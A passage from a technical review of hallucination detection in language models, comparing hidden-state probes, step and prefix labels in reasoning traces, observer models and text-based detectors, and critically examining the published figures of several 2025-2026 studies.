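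Each probe needs several training runs from different random starting points, and the test set has to be large. With 2,000 hallucinated entities and a true recall of 0.65, chance can move the measured recall by about 0.02 in either direction, which is more than the MLP probe's gain of 0.013 on LongFact. The actual uncertainty is larger because errors within an answer tend to be correlated. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole answers, and reduce the noise by comparing the two probes on the same entities.

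If the MLP probe still performed better, researchers could help explain why by training separate linear probes for names, dates, numbers and citations, with a simple classifier to choose between them. If these probes together matched the MLP, its advantage would come from treating different kinds of detail differently. If the MLP still outperformed them, that would be evidence of a curved boundary within a single kind of detail.

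## Following errors through a long chain of reasoning

A detector can check a name or a date in a biography mostly independently of the other details, but each step in a chain of reasoning builds on earlier ones. Suppose a model writes that three boxes of 12 pens contain 38 pens, and that giving away 10 leaves 28. The subtraction is valid, but the result is wrong because the first mistake carried over. The model might instead arrive at 26, either by correcting itself and writing that 3 × 12 is 36, or without mentioning the 38 again. The 38 would get the same token label in all three cases, and a label on the final answer would not distinguish the last two from solutions without a mistake.

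Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly with written reasoning, changed one step of the reasoning to introduce an error, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 28% of 21,238 continuations. The model ignored the error in 45% and openly corrected it in 27%. Errors led to wrong answers more often on harder tasks, from 4% of continuations on school mathematics to 41% on the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard.

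The split between recoveries that ignore the error and those that correct it is much less certain. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the language model that classified the continuations, the share of recoveries it labeled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. A model may also recover less often from its own mistakes than from inserted ones.

### Step labels and prefix labels

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step and gives it two labels. The step label is 1 if the sentence itself introduces something incorrect or unsupported. The prefix label is 1 if the reasoning up to and including that sentence is still affected by an error. In the pens example, "giving away 10 leaves 28" has a step label of 0 and a prefix label of 1. If a later sentence corrects the multiplication, both of its labels are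 0.

The reasoning came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts, and from BIG-Bench Hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first judged whether each final answer matched the reference answer, then labelled the sentences given that verdict. The last prefix label had to be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the team discarded traces that broke this rule. Experts who reviewed 5% of the remaining traces agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time.

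The paper describes its data as over 10,000 traces with more than 200,000 steps, over 40,000 of them hallucinated. Its table lists 9,900 traces, of which about 8,200 remained after filtering. The step count of 202,265 matches the description, and the published rates imply that about 54,000 steps were hallucinated. The reasoning-trained model hallucinated in 14% of its steps, compared with 39% for Llama and 36% for Qwen.

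### The two probes

The step probe takes as input one vector per sentence, a weighted average of the tokens' hidden states at one layer. The weights increase towards the end of the sentence because the hidden states of later tokens can contain information from earlier ones. The last token always has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the first. In a 20-token sentence, the last token has 7.9% of the weight and the first has 2.9%.

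This probe had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama, 0.87 for Qwen and 0.93 for the DeepSeek version. Averaging over everything written so far, instead of only the current sentence, lowered these scores by 0.03 to 0.06. The exact weighting matters less. For Llama, using only the last token of each sentence raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.855, more than half of the full improvement to 0.878.

The prefix probe receives the same vector together with the step probe's score. Let sₜ be the step score for sentence t and pₜ the prefix score. The training loss is

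L = (1/T) Σₜ wₜ·CE(pₜ, prefix label) + λ Σₜ Δₜ²sₜ², where Δₜ = max(0, sₜ − pₜ)

The weight wₜ is 1 except at the last sentence, where it is larger to make the final score agree with whether the answer was right. The second sum penalises a prefix score that stays low when the step probe gives a high score. If the step score sₜ is 0.9 and the prefix score pₜ is 0.3, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.6² × 0.9² ≈ 0.29. If sₜ is 0.4 and pₜ is 0.1, it is about 0.014.

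The loss has no such penalty when the prefix score stays high after the step score has fallen. Lu and colleagues observe that prefix scores rise quickly after an error but fall only after several correct sentences, and they present this as a property of hallucination in reasoning. Their loss has the same asymmetry, so it may have caused part of the effect. Training the prefix probe without the second sum would show how much of the effect comes from the loss.

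### A trace in which the score rises and falls

One question in the data is when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identifies René Descartes, then digresses to his birthplace. In sentence 15 it claims that he is "commonly known to be born in the Netherlands", and over the next few sentences it confuses two towns and makes up a place called "Herveyn". It returns to the question in sentence 22 and ends with the correct dates, 1596 to 1650.

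| Sentence | 0 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix score | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The score follows the detour reasonably well. It passes the alarm threshold of 0.5 one sentence after the first false claim, which is early enough to be useful. But it is still 0.71 when the reasoning ends, so the detector would flag a correct answer.

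The labels are also debatable. In sentence 21, the model correctly concludes that Descartes was born in France, yet the step label is 1. Lu and colleagues call the trace a case of self-correction, but the model mostly stops discussing his birthplace, which was irrelevant to the question.

A second published trace has a more serious problem because its reference answer is wrong. The printed puzzle includes the statement that Mya finished second-to-last among five golfers, and the question is who finished second-to-last. The model answers Mya after a long and contradictory argument, but the dataset lists Dan as the correct answer. Because the labels have to agree with the reference answer, the trace ends with a prefix label of 1 even though the model's answer was right.

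Sentence 12 of the same trace contains a false claim that two of the puzzle's statements are inconsistent. The prefix score jumps from 0.24 to 0.52, but both labels are still 0. Lu and colleagues describe this as an early warning of the hallucination. They also call the sentence a critical error, so a simpler explanation is that the probe responded to a mistake that had not been labeled.

### What the 78% measures

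Lu and colleagues write that their method correctly identifies 78% of traces "as reasoning unfolds". The matching figure in their results is 78.03%, the method's accuracy for Llama at the last sentence. This is the share of traces whose final prefix score falls on the side of the threshold that matches whether the answer was right. The Descartes trace would count as a failure by this measure.

The table compares this accuracy with the accuracy of giving every trace the more common verdict, assuming that the test traces have the same share of wrong answers as the whole dataset.

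| Model | Wrong answers | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the probe | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 66.6% | 76.1% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek version of Llama | 48.3% | 51.7% | 87.5% | 0.92 |

For Llama, labeling every answer wrong is nearly as accurate as using the probe. The result for the DeepSeek version is much stronger, although the paper highlights the 78%. None of these figures measures early detection, because each prediction comes after the reasoning has ended.

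The prefix probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88 when scored at every sentence. The paper's claim of "over 87% accuracy" seems to refer to these figures, since Llama's accuracy was 79%. Part of the probes' performance may come from each sentence's position in the trace. Errors accumulate, so late prefixes are more likely to be labeled 1, and a detector that only counted sentences would beat chance. For Llama, AUROC falls from 0.87 over all sentences to 0.73 at the last one, where a sentence count gives only the length of the trace. The paper does not test a rule based on position.

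### Hidden states as a path

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first wrong step by examining how the hidden state changes from one step to the next. They average the hidden states within each step to get one point per step, and treat the points as a path. They hypothesize that the path moves in fairly regular ways while the reasoning is correct, and that the first error causes an unusual jump.

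They begin by reducing each point to 16 numbers. Let μ₀ and C₀ be the average and covariance of correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ those of first errors. The 16 directions are the leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

This favours directions in which first errors differ from correct steps on average, as in the mean-shift study, or vary more than correct steps do. With zₜ for the reduced point at step t, the position and movement at that step are

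φₜ = [zₜ, zₜ − zₜ₋₁, zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂]

The second part is the latest move, and the third is the change from the move before it.

Transport cost usually means the least total cost of moving one collection of points onto another, where the cost of a move is the squared distance. Here one of the collections is the single point φₜ, so there is only one way to do it, and the cost simplifies to

S(t) = ‖φₜ − m‖² + constant

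where m is the average of φ over correct steps and the constant is their total variance. Suppose, using only two numbers, that m is (1, 0) and the constant is 0.5. A step at (1.5, 0) costs 0.75, and a step at (4, 2) costs 13.5. The transport cost is therefore a squared distance from the typical correct step.

Alvarez and Baheri prove that the first step to exceed a threshold on S is probably the first error, provided that first errors reliably score higher on S than correct steps. That condition has to be tested empirically, and their experiments do not test S directly. They instead use neural networks trained on related measurements or on the hidden states themselves.

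### The teacher and the student

The first detector, the teacher, is a small MLP that receives zₜ and measurements of distance, speed and direction. It measures each step relative to the average and spread of the correct steps in the same trace, so it needs that trace's true labels and can't be used in practice. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound that shows how much signal the hidden states contain.

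That interpretation is doubtful, because using the labels to choose which steps to average can make the wrong step look different even when it isn't. Suppose that n correct steps and one wrong step all come from the same distribution, with variance σ² in each dimension. The average is taken over the correct steps, so it tends to lie closer to them. Their expected squared distance from it is σ²(1 − 1/n) per dimension, compared with σ²(1 + 1/n) for the wrong step. With five correct steps, these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ². In 16 independent, normally distributed dimensions, the wrong step would be further from the average than a given correct step about 79% of the time.

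It is unclear how much this leak helped the teacher. It would help explain why the teacher scored between 0.90 and 0.92 whichever language model it was trained or tested on. But the teacher's AUROC on one new dataset was only 0.59, so the leak can't have helped equally everywhere. Leaving the step under test out of the average would remove the leak.

The student is a BiLSTM, a network that reads the sequence of steps both forwards and backwards. It is trained on labelled traces to match both the labels and the teacher's scores, but it needs no labels for the trace it evaluates. Because it also reads backwards from the last step, it can run only once the trace is complete, so it can't detect errors as they appear.

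### How often it finds the first error

Alvarez and Baheri used four datasets. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions with labels for each step, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA are not collections of step-by-step reasoning. Where a dataset had no marked steps, they split the text at line breaks and sentence ends. The table shows how often each detector located the first error exactly.

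| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs labels) | 68.7% | 88.4% | 68.7% | 93.2% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% | 78.6% | 96.8% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 89.3% |
| Token entropy | 46.3% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 68.5% |
| Perplexity | 43.2% | 39.0% | 46.4% | 78.2% |
| LLM-Check (attention) | 43.8% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 50.0% |

The student beat every baseline on three datasets but did worse than three of the four on ProcessBench. Token entropy did better than the student there, even though its AUROC for single steps was only 0.57, compared with the student's 0.75. One possible reason is that solutions without errors may count towards the accuracy, and a detector that rarely flags anything gets nearly all of those right.

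The usual ProcessBench scoring avoids this by measuring accuracy separately on solutions with and without errors and taking the harmonic mean of the two, so a detector that never flags anything scores zero (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). As a rough comparison, the text-reading method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) found the first error in 68% to 81% of faulty solutions and correctly passed 91% to 95% of error-free ones on school mathematics, the easiest part of ProcessBench.

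The student failed when the dataset changed. For the next table, Alvarez and Baheri trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth.

| Held-out dataset | Teacher, AUROC | Student, AUROC | Student, first error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.59 | 0.63 | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 0.69 | 0.51 | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.87 | 0.58 | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.91 | 0.51 | 50.4% |

On PRM800K, the student's AUROC was 0.998 when its training data included that dataset and 0.51 when it didn't. The near-perfect score suggests that the student found a cue specific to PRM800K. For example, if the solutions tended to stop soon after the first error, a network that reads backwards could find the error by counting from the end. On ProcessBench, the student located more first errors without training on that dataset (38.7%) than with it (34.4%), so the measure probably depends on more than the ability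 to locate errors.

Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the signal persists across datasets but is hard to recover without labels. However, even the teacher did poorly on the two mathematical reasoning datasets. They also report that the student failed when it was trained on one language model's hidden states and tested on another's, with AUROCs from 0.33 to 0.59. This is expected, because the same position in two models' hidden states doesn't represent the same thing. A developer could retrain the student for each model.

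### First errors and points of no return

Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as wrong, even if the model recovers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same convention for prefixes. This convention suits a verifier that looks for the earliest flaw, but it would count the correct dates in the Descartes trace as errors.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, instead looked for the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable. From many points in each solution, they had the model continue several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They defined the critical step as the first one from which this success rate stays at or below 10%, so a mistake that the model could still easily repair doesn't count.

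In ten runs, no probe trained to find the critical step in Qwen3-4B's solutions to hard mathematics problems beat a rule that uses only the solution's length. The rule always guesses the same fraction of the way through. With a fraction of 0.7, for example, it would guess step 15 of a 21-step solution. The rule came within two steps of the critical step in 46.9% of cases, compared with 46.3% for the probes.

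The hidden states may still contain some information about the critical step. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups, and the labels are noisy because they are based on so few continuations. But the result shows why a detector said to locate errors should be compared with predictions from position alone. Alvarez and Baheri also omit this comparison.

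A high score early in a solution may also predict that the model will fail later. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used only the first step to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B would get a mathematics problem wrong. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of the step. The sample had only 89 solutions, and the probe may partly have recognised hard problems. Either way, a system that rewrites any step that triggers an alarm could rewrite a correct one. Over complete solutions, an MLP (0.944) did no better than the linear probe (0.955), so this experiment doesn't support the claim that free text needs nonlinear probes.

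### Invented facts and invalid steps

The word "hallucination" fits some of these errors better than others. "Herveyn" is a factual hallucination. Placing Ana third and Mya fourth contradicts the puzzle's text, in which Ana finished below Mya, so it is a grounding hallucination. But the claim that two compatible statements are inconsistent is a faulty inference, not a made-up fact. A step can even be invalid when its conclusion is true, as in "97 is prime because it is odd". For the labelled steps in ProcessBench and PRM800K, "reasoning error" is the more accurate term.

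There is no obvious reason why a probe that responds to weak recall of a name should also respond to a mistake in algebra. The two may overlap somewhat, since the probes trained on invented names and dates also predicted which MATH answers were wrong. The student's failure on new datasets suggests otherwise, but those datasets differ in format and length as well as in the type of error.

The data from Lu and colleagues would allow a cleaner test, because the fact-based questions from MuSiQue and the puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard were labelled using the same procedure. They report only scores pooled across both types of question, and a probe could raise its pooled score by recognising the type, as it could on RAGTruth. Training the probes on one type and testing them on the other, with each type scored separately, would show whether they detect invented facts, faulty logic or both.

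## Reading the text with a different model

Alvarez and Baheri found that a probe trained on one model can't interpret another model's hidden states. Researchers can still use it to assess the other model's answer by running the text through the probe's own model with forced decoding and applying the probe to the resulting hidden states. The model that wrote the text is called the generator, and the model that processes it for the probe is called the observer.

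If a probe works as well on a model that only reads the text as on the model that wrote it, the probe doesn't need any private signal from the writing model about its own errors. It would be closer to a fact-checker that reads the text.

### Probes on one model, text from another

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of their five models on that model's own labelled answers, then tested every probe on the answers of all five. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. The source of the training text also mattered little. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer can reuse labels that others have made for a different model's answers. Han and colleagues had also found that small open models could be used to check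 claims from other models.

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model. Some of these signs may be in the text, such as an oddly precise date in a passage about an obscure person. Others may come from the observer's memory. Language models learn from much of the same text, so an observer tends to have weak recall of the same subjects as the generator. Its recall of a person is therefore a fair guide to whether the generator was guessing. The transfer results don't show how much each source contributes.

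Probes on larger models did better, whichever model wrote the text. Larger models recall more facts, which could explain this, but their probes also had more trainable parameters. Llama-3.3-70B has 2.5 times as many layers as Llama-3.1-8B, and its hidden states are twice as wide, so its LoRA adapters are about five times as large at the same settings.

All the probes did worse on text from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small observer lacks the knowledge to confirm the correct details in a larger model's text. That can't fully explain the drop, because the probe on the largest model showed the same pattern. Larger models' mistakes may also be subtler, or the web-search labels may be less reliable for the more obscure details in their answers.

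### Does the generator have private knowledge?

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) directly tests whether a model can judge its own answers better than another model can. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU questions were correct. In one comparison, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. In another, the two did about equally well on each model's answers. Neither had a clear advantage on its own answers, and the researchers conclude that the strength of the predicting model matters more than whether it wrote the answers.

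But two models often fail on the same questions, which can hide any advantage of probing the generator's own hidden states. Suppose the generator and another model are both right or both wrong on 85% of questions, and probes on the two models are equally accurate there. If the probe on the generator is 20 percentage points more accurate on the other 15%, its advantage over all questions is only 3 points.

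In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked separately at questions where the models disagreed. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states that either that model or another model produced for the question. Over all questions, the model's own states predicted correctness no better than the other model's. Where the models disagreed, its own states were consistently better predictors for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The factual advantage emerged gradually from the early-to-middle layers onward, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from its own memory.

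This difference makes sense because any capable model can check a multiplication from the text, but whether a generator has stored a particular birth date depends on that generator. But the result does not carry over directly to long answers. These classifiers read only the question, while a model that reads the finished text can also compare the stated date with its own memory.

Researchers could test for private knowledge in free text using the labelled answers from Obeso and colleagues. They could ask the generator and the observer directly for each labelled detail several times, and keep the details that only one of them reliably recalls. If a probe on the generator did better on these details than an equally well-trained probe on the observer, the generator's probe would be using private knowledge.

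Even then, probing an observer that recalls many more facts could catch more errors overall than probing the generator, despite missing the generator's private signal. For the strongest generators, however, no stronger observer exists.

### Marking where a hallucination begins

Gupta and Buscaldi (*External Observers May See More Clearly*, 2026) compared observers with generators on single tokens. They tagged each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, inside one, or outside any span. SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion) answered questions from PsiloQA, and Mistral-7B answered RAGTruth questions from supplied passages. Beginnings made up only 2.4% of tokens for SmolLM2 and 0.5% for Mistral.

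Their simplest detector is an MLP that judges each token's hidden states separately. The second adds a BiLSTM, the kind of two-way network that Alvarez and Baheri used. A third adds a conditional random field (CRF), which scores a whole sequence of tags z at once:

score(z) = Σₜ [eₜ(zₜ) + A(zₜ₋₁, zₜ)]

Here eₜ(zₜ) is the network's score for giving token t the tag zₜ, and A is a learned score for one tag following another. If A is very low for "inside" after "outside", the CRF will not output a span without a beginning. The last two detectors add an attention layer or replace the BiLSTM with BERT, an older language model.

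The table shows F1 when each detector reads the generator's own hidden states, with beginnings before the slash and insides after it.

| Detector | SmolLM2 | TinyLlama | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.46 |
| BiLSTM | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.32 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.42 |
| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.79 | 0.24 / 0.39 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.40 |
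| BERT and CRF | 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.34 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.18 |

The richer detectors hardly improve on the MLP. The CRF raises precision on the beginnings of hallucinations, from 0.29 to 0.42 for SmolLM2, but it misses more of them. As with attention pooling, the gains may be small because the hidden states already contain information from earlier tokens. They may also be small because the BiLSTM detectors receive only the 64 numbers per token that the trained MLP extracts, so they can't recover anything the MLP discarded. The 0.80 for TinyLlama is only modestly above the 0.73 that a detector would score by tagging every token as a hallucinated continuation, since 57% of TinyLlama's tokens are. Gupta and Buscaldi did not test a linear probe.

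Observers did better than SmolLM2 itself on SmolLM2's text. With the MLP, F1 for beginnings was 0.35 using SmolLM2's own hidden states, 0.39 using those of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.48 using those of Gemma 2 2B. Gupta and Buscaldi point out that these observers are more capable models than SmolLM2. The choice of layers also matters. They had selected layers where the average hidden states of hallucinated and correct text differed most in direction. When they later tried one random set of layers, the MLP on SmolLM2's own states scored 0.44, about two thirds of the way from 0.35 to Gemma's 0.48.

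To test whether the results came from using a stronger model as the reader, they had SmolLM2 read text written by the larger Mistral-7B. The table below gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting the beginnings of hallucinations, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered. Random scores would give an area of 0.005.

| Detector | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2 as observer |
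|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT and CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The observer is ahead only in the three rows with a CRF. In those rows, Gupta and Buscaldi multiplied the observers' CRF tag scores by class weights before decoding but did not do this for Mistral's own states, which could account for some or all of the advantage. The test also contains only 57 beginnings, and each detector was trained once. Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge both of these last two limits and call the evidence preliminary. It suggests that a small observer's states can be nearly as useful for detection as a larger generator's when the source is in the prompt, but not that they are more useful.

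### When the source is in the prompt

An observer is well suited to detecting grounding hallucinations, because it can compare the answer with the source and doesn't need to know the facts. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on an observer's hidden state at the final full stop. The probe reached an F1 of 0.97 on one collection of news articles and 0.99 on another. But GPT-4.1 had written both the supported and the unsupported sentences on request, so this was the paired-example setting with a different model reading the text. The probe also transferred well between the two collections, though the errors in both came from the same kind of prompt. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may contain artefacts that make detection look easier than it is.

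They also built ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning. For example, a bald character goes for a haircut. On these stories, the probe scored 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. If half the endings are contradictory, flagging every story would score 0.67.

Further training on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings raised the score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.75 to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the gain to the observer adapting to this kind of text. However, if the training endings included some from the test stories, the observer may have memorised them instead.

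The probe may partly measure repetition. Among a million passages of ordinary text, those with the lowest scores consistently contained repeated phrases or quotations. O'Neill and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as it wrote summaries. The hallucination rate was 86% with the strongest push towards hallucination and 35% with the strongest push away from it, while the repetition rate rose from below 5% to 84%. A sentence that repeats its source is rarely unsupported, so a probe could do well on news by detecting text that doesn't repeat the source.

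Human-labelled errors, such as those in the RAGTruth dataset, give a better test. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested seven observer models on RAGTruth responses. They measured how much each attention head attended to the source, how concentrated its attention was, and 16 other kinds of signal, then combined four classifiers. AUROC ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, although the largest observer had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. All seven systems also used the output of the same ready-made hallucination detector, which may have narrowed the differences.

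### A linear probe on the average hidden state

*Grounding Probes* reports higher scores on RAGTruth with a simpler detector. An observer model reads the source, question and response in one pass. The detector averages the hidden states of the response tokens at a middle layer, rescales each dimension to the same spread, and keeps the 512 directions in which the averages vary most. Logistic regression then gives one score for the response. Every step before the final sigmoid is linear, so together they reduce to a single weighted sum.

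On RAGTruth's test set, AUROC was 0.879 for an observer with 3 billion parameters and 0.894 for one with 14 billion. The probe overfitted unless its flexibility was limited. With a standard penalty on large weights and no reduction to 512 directions, it nearly memorised its 15,090 training responses, and its test AUROC fell to between 0.786 and 0.851. A stronger, tuned penalty without the reduction did slightly better than the reduction, at 0.886 to 0.900. *Grounding Probes* didn't test an MLP probe, so its results don't show whether a curved boundary would have helped.

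The same observers did much worse when prompted to say whether any part of the response was unsupported. Their probability of answering "Yes" had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. The researchers conclude that the hidden state contains information that the observers' answers don't reflect. However, the probe was trained on thousands of human labels, while the researchers tried only one prompt and did not tune it. A probe can also learn the RAGTruth annotators' conventions from the labels, which a prompted model is not given. Fine-tuning the observers on the same labels would show how much of the gap comes from training.

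Averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised AUROC to 0.924. LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters that marks unsupported spans, scored 0.864 on its own. The two complement each other because the probe does much better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746) and LettuceDetect does slightly better on structured data. The researchers chose the weights using the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC.

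Pooling the six generators inflates these figures, as it may have done for CORTEX. When AUROC is calculated for each generator and then averaged, the probe's score falls from 0.894 to 0.857 and the blend's from 0.924 to 0.896. On GPT-4's responses, the probe's AUROC was 0.811. At the default threshold, its F1 was only about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses. A developer would have to set a new threshold for a generator that hallucinates less often.

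The probe seems to work on generators it has not seen. Leaving one generator out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02, even when the researchers also removed the test prompts from the training data. However, all six generators date from 2023. On HaluEval, the probe transferred well only to question answering.

*Grounding Probes* has no probe on the generators, so these results don't show whether probing an observer works better or worse than probing the generator's own hidden states. On Llama-2-7B's responses, the observer probe scored 0.842, while the linear probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on Llama's own states scored 0.80. But that 0.80 is probably too low, since it seems to come from yes-or-no decisions. The two probes also had different training data.

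The ranking of methods depends on the dataset. MiniCheck, a text-based verifier trained to check claims against documents, scored only 0.663 on the RAGTruth responses. But it did better than Singh and colleagues' seven observers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten grounding tasks that they had kept out of training. Its balanced accuracy was 75%, and the observers' ranged from 67% to 70%. Singh and colleagues attribute the observers' lower accuracy to the length of the sources, which they had cut to 1,200 characters in training but which averaged about 3,000 in the new test. Whether or not that is the cause, the observers' high scores on RAGTruth depend partly on having been trained on it.

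### Detectors trained to read the text

A developer who runs a separate model for detection can also retrain all of its weights without harming the generator's answers. LoRA adapters can make those answers worse.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models to score every token in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Four language models marked the errors in the training solutions, and the team weighted these judgements by how well they matched labels from stronger models. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. F1 is calculated on solutions with errors, and the last column shows how many tokens the detector wrongly flagged in error-free solutions.

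| Model size | F1 before training | F1 after training | Wrongly flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.10 | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.9% |
| 4 billion | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.9% |
| 8 billion | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.3% |

After training, the smallest detector found errors about as well as the largest, but it raised four times as many false alarms. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, it would flag 26 on average and the largest would flag 6 or 7. On harder problems, the larger detectors also had a somewhat higher F1.

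The detectors transferred unevenly. The largest detector's F1 stayed high on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B but fell to 0.41 on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Min and colleagues describe Gemini's text as a more difficult shift from the training data, but adding Gemini's solutions to that data, along with code, raised F1 only to 0.42. Unfamiliar style therefore seems unlikely to explain the drop, and Gemini's errors may be harder to find. The detector's low scores on programs by GPT-4o-mini evidently came from too little training on code, since the added data raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.74 on one benchmark and from 0.41 to 0.70 on another.

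*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* describes a much smaller detector for grounding errors. It computes 33 numbers for each word of a response. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Some of the others come from a model that checks whether the source supports the sentence, and the rest come from TinyLlama, which measures how predictable the word is. A small recurrent network, a BiGRU, processes these numbers in both directions.

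The BiGRU's word-level AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.840. A linear classifier that judged each word separately scored 0.730, and an MLP with about as many parameters as the BiGRU scored 0.765. When the words were shuffled, the BiGRU scored 0.791, so nearly half of its advantage over the linear classifier came from word order. Order helps because errors come in runs, with the next word also hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated word, compared with 0.6% after a correct one.

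The MLP's advantage over the linear classifier is one of the clearer examples of a nonlinear detector doing better on free text. But both detectors use 33 hand-built measurements as input instead of hidden states, so the result doesn't show that a probe on hidden states has to be nonlinear.

For generators left out of training, the average AUROC was 0.808, and the lowest was 0.781, for GPT-4. The BiGRU was weak at locating exact spans, with an F1 of 0.39 compared with 0.59 for LettuceDetect.

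Based on its review of earlier work, the paper also states that hidden-state probes score lower on single tokens than on whole responses, but none of its experiments include such a probe. Its closest comparison gives some support to using a model's internals. On responses from the open generators, the 33 measurements scored 0.819, attention patterns from Qwen3-14B as an observer scored 0.838 with the same network, and both together scored 0.866. Furumai and colleagues' high token scores with an observer's hidden states also support using internals, though they cover only RAGTruth's questions.

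### Cost, delay and access

A company can attach a linear probe to its own model, while customers without access to the hidden states can run an observer over the text. A model uses about as much computation to read a token as to write one, so an observer with 8 billion parameters adds about 11% to the computation of a generator with 70 billion. The observer can also process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token.

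| Detector | Extra computation | Scores available | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the generator | One weighted sum per token | With each token | Generator's hidden states |
| LoRA probe on an observer, Obeso and colleagues | One pass through a model of 7 to 70 billion parameters | With each token, if the observer keeps up | Prompt and answer |
| BiLSTM on an observer, Gupta and Buscaldi | One pass through a model of about 2 billion, plus a small network | After the answer | Prompt and answer |
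| Linear probe on an observer, *Grounding Probes* | One pass through a model of 3 to 14 billion | After the answer | Source, question and answer |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3, Min and colleagues | One pass through a model of 0.6 to 8 billion | After the answer | Question and answer |
| BiGRU, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* | Passes through models of 0.35 and 1.1 billion, plus a small network | After the answer | Source and answer |

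Even detectors that wait for the whole answer can be fast. The observers in *Grounding Probes* took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per response on an A100, a common data-centre processor. That is fast enough to check an answer before showing it, but if the text appears as it is generated, the reader will already have seen any error. The probe also gives one score for the whole response, so it can't show which words to distrust.

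A version of the BiGRU that reads only forwards scored 0.802, compared with 0.840 for the original. Even this version can't score each word immediately, because some of its measurements use the complete sentence or the length of the response. A live system would have to replace those measurements or wait for them.

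## Using probe scores to train the model

*Features as Rewards* uses probe scores to train the model, rather than only to highlight a word or stop an answer. The study was published in February 2026 by Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining neural networks. Its researchers reported training Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct or withdraw its own hallucinations, using probes to score each attempt.

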